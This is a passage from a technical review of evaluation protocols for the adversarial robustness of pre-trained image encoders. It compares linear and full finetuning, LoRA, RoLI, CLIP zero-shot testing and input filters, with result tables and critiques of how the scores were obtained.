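Earlier results from Fan and colleagues suggest that ImageNet doesn't account for the five-point gap. They had made nearly the same replacement and found almost no difference. With ten clusters, robust accuracy under PGD was 50.12% using the ImageNet model and 50.10% using a CIFAR-10 one, and clean accuracy was slightly higher with the CIFAR-10 model.

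The different attacks can't explain this disagreement, because the clean accuracies differ too. Luo and colleagues' version reached only 73.23% on clean images, while Fan and colleagues got 80.34% with their CIFAR-10 version and 77.73% with no pseudo-labels. Something else in the rerun must have lowered the score. Luo and colleagues were right to ask for equal data, but part of DynACL's 7.58-point lead over this version of AdvCL probably comes from a weak rerun.

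Ordinary pre-training settings can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every update, in the adversarial stage of DeACL. Increasing it from 0.000001 to 0.0005 raised DeACL's score under SLF and AutoAttack from 34.77% to 45.31%. This 10.54-point gain is larger than DeACL's 6.18-point lead over ACL.

RoCL and ACL use the lower value, as is usual for contrastive learning. They might not gain ten points from the higher one, since they combine contrastive learning and adversarial training in a single stage and the two may need different settings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the older methods in the same way might improve them too. Until someone does, DeACL's lead is evidence for its method and settings together.

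### The RobustSSL benchmark and AutoLoRa

The RobustSSL benchmark tries to remove some of this variation. It provides shared finetuning code and a collection of pre-trained models, and it keeps separate leaderboards for SLF, ALF and AFF. Each entry has three scores:

- robust accuracy under the standard version of AutoAttack;
- corruption accuracy, the average over images with common defects such as noise or blur, at five levels of severity;
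- standard accuracy on clean images.

Separate leaderboards make sense because rankings often change between protocols, and requiring AutoAttack prevents the reversals seen with PGD. A leaderboard goes out of date when people stop submitting, so it helps to check the date of the newest entries before treating the top method as the current best.

Corruption accuracy needs to be read alongside clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that ACL beat DynACL on corrupted CIFAR-10 images after SLF, and they suspect that DynACL's weaker augmentations late in training make it overfit. At the mildest severity they tested, ACL scored 76.57% and DynACL 73.92%. But ACL was 2.88 points better on clean images, so it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than DynACL did. At the highest severity, ACL lost 15.49 points and DynACL 12.88.

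RobustSSL allows two ways of finetuning. In "vanilla" finetuning, submitters choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size for each model, so a carefully tuned entry can beat a better encoder whose submitter tuned less. The alternative is AutoLoRa, a 2023 framework that automatically schedules the learning rate and sets the other hyperparameters.

Xu and colleagues turned to AutoLoRa after noticing that scores on new datasets were sensitive to finetuning settings. They used it to compare DynACL with and without AIR. These are the robust accuracies after pre-training on CIFAR-10 and finetuning on STL-10:

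| Protocol | Usual settings: DynACL | Usual settings: with AIR | AutoLoRa: DynACL | AutoLoRa: with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLF | 28.52% | 29.88% | 29.68% | 29.75% |
| ALF | 29.13% | 31.24% | 31.34% | 31.65% |
| AFF | 35.25% | 35.66% | 35.55% | 35.81% |

They conclude that AutoLoRa improves every result and that AIR still comes out ahead. With AutoLoRa, however, AIR's lead over plain DynACL in robust accuracy shrinks from 1.36 to 0.07 points under SLF and from 2.11 to 0.31 under ALF. Most of the original lead evidently came from finetuning settings that suited plain DynACL badly. AIR's small leads on transfer from CIFAR-100 to STL-10 hardly changed, however.

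The claim that AutoLoRa always helps isn't quite right either, because the accuracies printed in the paper give a loss of 0.13 points for AIR under SLF, where the paper lists a gain of 0.11.

Clean accuracy changed much more. Under ALF, AutoLoRa raised plain DynACL's clean accuracy from 49.53% to 57.74% with the same encoder. AutoLoRa makes comparisons more even by applying the same automatic procedure to every encoder, but this recipe could still suit some encoders better than others.

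### What a report has to state

For someone else to reproduce a score, the report needs to give these details along with the protocol's name:

- **Attack:** the AutoAttack version and budget. For PGD, also the number of steps, the step size and whether it starts from random points.
- **Normalisation:** which set the network used in finetuning and in testing, and whether the stored averages stayed fixed.
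- **Finetuning:** the loss and any TRADES weight, the learning-rate schedule, the number of epochs, the batch size, and how many settings the researchers tried for each method.
- **Version scored:** the last or the best, and which images decided what counted as best.
- **Data:** everything that influenced pre-training, including the data behind any model that supplied pseudo-labels.
- **Baselines:** whether each score comes from another paper, from released weights or from a new pre-training run.
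- **Repeats:** how many there were, and whether they repeated the pre-training or only the finetuning.

Releasing the weights and the finetuning code helps even more than a complete description. Xu and colleagues used both for DynACL, and their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were within 0.07 points of the originals under all three protocols, but their clean accuracy under SLF was 2.02 points lower. The released weights may come from a version pre-trained without DynACL's momentum encoder (a slowly updated copy of the network), since Luo and colleagues also measured about 75% clean accuracy without it.

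## Do the protocols work for large pre-trained models and other tasks?

Most scores so far come from ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and from images of 32 by 32 pixels. Many people now start from much larger encoders, and some want to outline objects or estimate distances instead of classifying images. SLF, ALF and AFF still work on large models, but they don't cover several common ways of using those models.

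### Between a frozen encoder and a fully trained one

Storing a separate copy of a large encoder for every task is expensive, so many users train a small set of weights and leave the rest alone. LoRA, for example, keeps a pre-trained weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here *r* is the width of the thin matrices and α is a scaling constant. *B* starts at zero, so the encoder is initially identical to the pre-trained one. For a 768 by 768 matrix and *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together have about 4% as many weights as *W*<sub>0</sub>. The other partial methods are adapters, bias tuning and visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable vectors to the input of each attention layer. Li and colleagues also tested adapters and bias tuning.

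In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, researchers compared these methods with linear and full finetuning, always training on attacked images. They used ViT-B, a vision transformer with over 80 million weights, and started either from ordinary ImageNet weights or from weights adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet at 4/255. These are the robust accuracies under 10-step PGD at 8/255:

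| What trains | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, robust start | Caltech256, ordinary start | Caltech256, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head (ALF) | 0.21% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 48.22% |
| Visual prompts | 31.40% | 54.25% | 9.89% | 46.79% |
| Biases | 31.19% | 52.94% | 16.07% | 47.19% |
| LoRA | 47.68% | 56.28% | 1.07% | 45.16% |
| Adapters | 29.13% | 52.63% | 10.94% | 46.51% |
| Everything (AFF) | 50.45% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 36.68% |

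The researchers conclude that a robust pre-trained model is necessary. This conclusion is clearly right for linear heads, where robust pre-training adds 36 points on CIFAR-10 and 48 on Caltech256, but too strong for full finetuning on CIFAR-10, where the difference is 1.17 points.

The partial methods fall in between on both datasets. Their scores therefore combine robustness from pre-training with robustness added by finetuning, in proportions that vary a lot. LoRA made the ordinary encoder fairly robust on CIFAR-10, but on Caltech256 it left the encoder with about 1% accuracy even on clean images, much like the failures Ngnawé and colleagues found when finetuning started from non-robust models. Anyone using a partial method to judge a robust encoder should also run it on an ordinary one, for the same reason that AFF needs a random-initialisation baseline.

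The table also qualifies an earlier result. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA did worse than full finetuning on transformers pre-trained without attacks, and the ordinary ViT-B shows the same order. With the robust ViT-B, however, LoRA beats full finetuning by 4.66 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.48 on Caltech256. Updating the whole encoder seems to help most when the encoder isn't already robust. This doesn't always hold, since full finetuning still came first on CIFAR-10 with a robust Swin transformer.

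### Using ALF as the first stage of AFF

On Caltech256, the robust ViT-B does best when only the linear head is trained. The same is true of the Swin transformer, which scores 54.47% with ALF and 49.13% with AFF. To find out why, the researchers finetuned the robust Swin on clean images and counted the robustness that remained as inherited. SLF kept 47.10%, while full finetuning on clean images kept 0.16%. They concluded that robustness under ALF is mostly inherited, while robustness under AFF comes almost entirely from finetuning.

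The conclusion about adversarial full finetuning (AFF) is too strong, because training on attacked images may preserve robustness that training on clean images destroys. AFF from the ordinary Swin weights reached 34.77% robust accuracy, so starting from robust weights added about 14 points, not 0.16.

They also looked for a way to predict when ALF would win, using two ratios:

$$
\text{transferred accuracy}=\frac{\text{clean}_{\text{SLF}}-\text{clean}_{\text{full}}}{\text{clean}_{\text{full}}}
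\qquad
\text{transferred robustness}=\frac{\text{robust}_{\text{ALF}}-\text{robust}_{\text{AFF}}}{\text{robust}_{\text{AFF}}}
$$

The first ratio compares two classifiers trained on clean images, so it requires no attacks. Across 51 models on five datasets, its correlation with the second ratio was 0.896. The researchers paired every linear run with every full run on the same dataset, so the data points aren't independent, but the pattern is plausible. If a linear head nearly matches the clean accuracy of full finetuning, the features suit the task and there is little to gain from changing them.

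Their method, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), runs ALF first and then starts AFF from the resulting head. AFF usually starts with an untrained head, so the first gradients to reach the encoder pass through arbitrary weights and can damage good features. RoLI protects the encoder until the head has finished training, while Jiang and colleagues' zero head protects it for only one step.

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* gives these results for the robust Swin, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy under PGD second:

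| Dataset | ALF | AFF, random head | AFF, RoLI head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16% / 37.30% | 93.02% / 59.12% | 94.18% / 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65% / 25.46% | 74.36% / 35.62% | 76.25% / 37.38% |
| Caltech256 | 81.79% / 54.47% | 77.35% / 49.13% | 83.78% / 55.42% |
| Birds | 69.88% / 24.56% | 70.83% / 31.55% | 74.28% / 32.03% |
| Dogs | 91.55% / 45.45% | 65.85% / 24.79% | 91.55% / 45.57% |

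As in Zhao and Bagchi's tests, AFF with a random head sometimes does worse than ALF, here on Caltech256 and dogs. With the RoLI head, AFF has the highest robust accuracy on all five datasets. AFF can in principle always reach the ALF solution, and RoLI starts it there. The worse results with a random head therefore seem to come from AFF's starting point rather than from updating the encoder.

On the dog dataset, RoLI gains 20.78 points over ordinary AFF, which is two thirds of its total gain across the five datasets, but its scores there are almost the same as ALF's. Under AutoAttack, both score 73.5% at 4/255 and 30.9% at 8/255. Full finetuning added nothing measurable, so the gain on this dataset comes from ALF. On the other four datasets, RoLI's average gain in robust accuracy is about 2.6 points. A RoLI score is much easier to interpret next to the ALF score from its first stage, which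 the researcher has to produce anyway.

Starting AFF from a head trained on clean images gives part of RoLI's benefit, and the head trains much faster. On Caltech256, AFF from an SLF head reached 52.85%, achieving more than half of RoLI's improvement. On CIFAR-10, starting from an SLF head gained only 0.22 points over starting from a random one.

The attack budget also affects which method does better. On dogs under AutoAttack, ALF beat adapters with a random head 73.5% to 68.5% at 4/255, but lost 30.9% to 36.3% at 8/255. The researchers note that pre-training used attacks of 4/255. ALF depends heavily on the robustness gained in pre-training, while adapters can learn to resist the larger attacks used in finetuning.

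### Forty encoders, two kinds of update

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers far more architectures, although its only partial update is the linear head. With linear heads, robustly pre-trained encoders took the top three places. With 50 epochs of full finetuning, the value of robust pre-training depended on the network. The benchmark has five networks in both an ordinary and a robust version, each pre-trained with labels on the standard ImageNet. These are their average accuracies after full finetuning with TRADES, over the same six datasets and five kinds of test image as before:

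| Network | Main layers | Ordinary pre-training | Robust pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | convolution | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | convolution | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| DeiT-Small | attention | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ViT-Base | attention | 41.7% | 30.9% |

Robust pre-training raises one transformer's score by 21 points but lowers ViT-Base's by 11. The ViT-Base result conflicts with *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, where robust pre-training did better on both datasets. Tuning may be part of the reason, because the benchmark allowed 140 minutes of hyperparameter search for each configuration, so large networks got fewer trials than small ones.

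The amount of pre-training data mattered more than robust pre-training for ConvNeXt-Base. With ordinary supervised pre-training on the larger ImageNet-22k, the model averaged 66.0%, over ten points more than either version in the table.

CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, gave mixed results. A CLIP-trained ConvNeXt-Base averaged 64.7%, but a ViT-Base only 42.8%. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* also reports poor results from CLIP, with 5.29% robust accuracy after AFF on Caltech256, but it tested only a ViT, so its conclusion that large-scale pre-training can't replace robust pre-training may not apply to convolutional networks.

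The benchmark also suggests using linear heads to screen encoders before full finetuning. Linear-head scores predicted the 50-epoch results better than 5 epochs of full finetuning did, especially with TRADES. But they don't reliably identify the best encoder. The robust DeiT-Small with plain adversarial training ranked first of 80 with a linear head but 37th after 50 epochs of full finetuning.

### Segmentation and depth

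All three protocols extend to other tasks if the head has a suitable output and the attacker has a suitable loss. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) extended SLF this way in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. They finetuned DINO, a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, with DeACL to make a robust copy. They then froze both the original and the robust encoder and trained linear layers on clean images for classification, segmentation (predicting a class for every pixel) and depth estimation (predicting a distance for every pixel).

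They used two attacks at 8/255. A feature attack ignores the task and moves the encoder's output as far as possible, as in Nern and colleagues' sensitivity score. A task attack runs PGD on the loss of the complete model. For segmentation, it concentrates first on pixels that are still correct and later gives more weight to the wrong ones. Segmentation scores below are mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, where 1 is perfect. Depth scores are errors, so lower is better. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under the feature attack, then under the task attack:

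| Dataset and measure | Ordinary DINO | After DeACL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94% / 1% / 0% | 91% / 73% / 2% |
| STL-10, accuracy | 98% / 0% / 0% | 97% / 83% / 23% |
| Cityscapes, segmentation | 0.45 / 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.36 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| PASCAL VOC, segmentation | 0.56 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.30 / 0.02 |
| NYU Depth, error | 0.61 / 1.28 / 1.79 | 0.68 / 0.92 / 1.71 |

On CIFAR-10, the DeACL encoder kept 73% accuracy under the feature attack but only 2% under the task attack, because the direction of a feature shift matters as well as its length. A feature attack therefore can't replace an attack on the finished model.

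These results can't show whether robustness in classification predicts robustness in segmentation. They include only one robust encoder, and it has almost no robustness to task attacks except on STL-10. It scored 23% there but near zero on both segmentation datasets, which is a reason not to assume that robustness carries over. However, the images changed along with the task. Testing classification and segmentation on the same photographs would separate the effect of the task from that of the images.

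Kowalczuk and colleagues think DeACL failed on most datasets because the images differ from the ImageNet images used to train it. The higher score on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, fits this explanation. But they trained DeACL with attacks of 4/255, half the size of the test attacks, and didn't use weight decay. In experiments by DeACL's developers, weight decay improved the method by more than ten points. The near-zero scores are therefore good evidence about this encoder but weaker evidence about DeACL in general.

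They didn't try ALF or AFF. They do suggest adversarial tuning for each intended task, which could take either form.

### Classifying with no trained head

CLIP can classify images without any training on the task. Its text encoder *g* turns a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" into a vector, and the prediction is the class whose vector is most similar to the image's:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\; w_k\cdot\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|},\qquad w_k=\frac{g(t_k)}{\|g(t_k)\|}$$

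where *t*<sub>k</sub> is the sentence for class *k*. This is a linear head whose weights come from class names instead of training images. Measuring its robust accuracy requires no training labels from the test task, though the researcher still needs labels to build the attacks and score the answers.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, used this test on 14 datasets. The usual way to make CLIP robust, called TeCoA, is to finetune its image encoder on attacked ImageNet images with class labels. Their method, AdvFLYP, instead uses one million web images with captions and keeps CLIP's original contrastive loss, so the encoder learns to match each attacked image to its own caption. The full version also penalises changes in the features and in the matching probabilities. These are average accuracies, with attacks of 1/255:

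| Encoder | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

TGA-ZSR, which adds a penalty on the model's attention to image regions, ranks second in robustness under PGD but has none under AutoAttack. Gradient masking is the most likely cause, and it matters far more here than in the SLF results on small networks.

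The budget is an eighth of the usual one. At 4/255, the full version of AdvFLYP scored 3.98% under AutoAttack, so these encoders are much less robust than the figures above might suggest to someone used to CIFAR-10 results. Accuracy also varies widely around the average, from 78.50% on STL-10 to 3.46% on Country211, where the model has to name the country where a photograph was taken.

Of the three protocols, SLF is the closest to zero-shot testing, which measures how much protection an encoder gives a head not trained against attacks. Zero-shot testing doesn't show whether a better head could rely on steadier features, as ALF does, or whether the encoder is a good starting point for adversarial training, as AFF does. Unlike with SLF, a low zero-shot score may mean that the class names describe the images badly rather than that the features are fragile. Even the original CLIP had only 38.32%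 clean accuracy on the satellite images of EuroSAT. Training SLF and ALF heads on the AdvFLYP encoder would help separate these explanations.

The choice of finetuning data also affects the scores. On ImageNet, PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that stays closer to the original CLIP, had 39.42% robust accuracy under PGD, against 31.15% for the full version of AdvFLYP. But AdvFLYP led by about one point on average across ImageNet and four variants of it with, for example, sketches or unusual poses. Xing and colleagues argue that finetuning on ImageNet gives robustness that is partly specific to ImageNet.

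### Putting a filter in front of the encoder

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, left a large encoder frozen and trained a smaller network to clean up its input. Their method, CRoPD, uses an auto-encoder, which compresses an image with an encoder *E* and rebuilds it with a decoder *D*. The training objective is

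$$\min_{E,D}\;\sum_x \|D(E(x))-x\|^2+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{con}}\left(E(x+\delta),E(x)\right)$$

The first term keeps the rebuilt image close to the original. The second is an adversarial contrastive loss that keeps the compressed features stable under attack. Training the filter doesn't require access to the large encoder. Afterwards, a linear head is trained on the features the large encoder extracts from the rebuilt images.

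They compared CRoPD with all three protocols on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and cars), using ViT-MAE-Large, a transformer with about 300 million weights pre-trained without attacks:

| Setup | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| SLF | 99.54% | 19.14% |
| ALF | 97.28% | 65.76% |
| AFF | 99.30% | 95.39% |
| CRoPD, head trained on clean images | 96.66% | 80.28% |
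| CRoPD, head trained on attacked images | 96.41% | 87.03% |

ALF adds 46.62 points here but added nothing to the non-robust encoder of Addepalli and colleagues on CIFAR-100. Aeroplanes and cars look very different, so even this encoder probably has some steady features that separate them. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the filter raised the score of a clean-trained head from 1.19% to 40.31% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.56% to 79.31%.

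These figures may overstate robustness. CRoPD scored 66.05% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, almost 26 points higher than under PGD. AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, so something probably went wrong in that test, and the PGD score is the better upper bound on robust accuracy. Even PGD may have been too weak. On SVHN, a plain auto-encoder trained without attacks scored 93.43% under 10-step PGD but 67.79% under 20-step PGD, which suggests that ten steps were far too few.

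The filter also changes how to interpret a frozen-encoder score. The large encoder's weights are the same with and without the filter, so the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the filter rather than the pre-training. The large encoder still contributes a lot. When Liu and colleagues adversarially trained only the filter's small encoder as a classifier, it reached 65.58% clean and 25.61% robust accuracy, well below the combined system.

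On ImagenetTe, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training the filter and the head took 11.3 hours, about half of the 22.3 hours for AFF. On CIFAR-100 it took 8.0 hours, compared with 19.6 for AFF, but the large encoder had first been finetuned on clean images. That step took 7.3 hours, which removes most of the saving.
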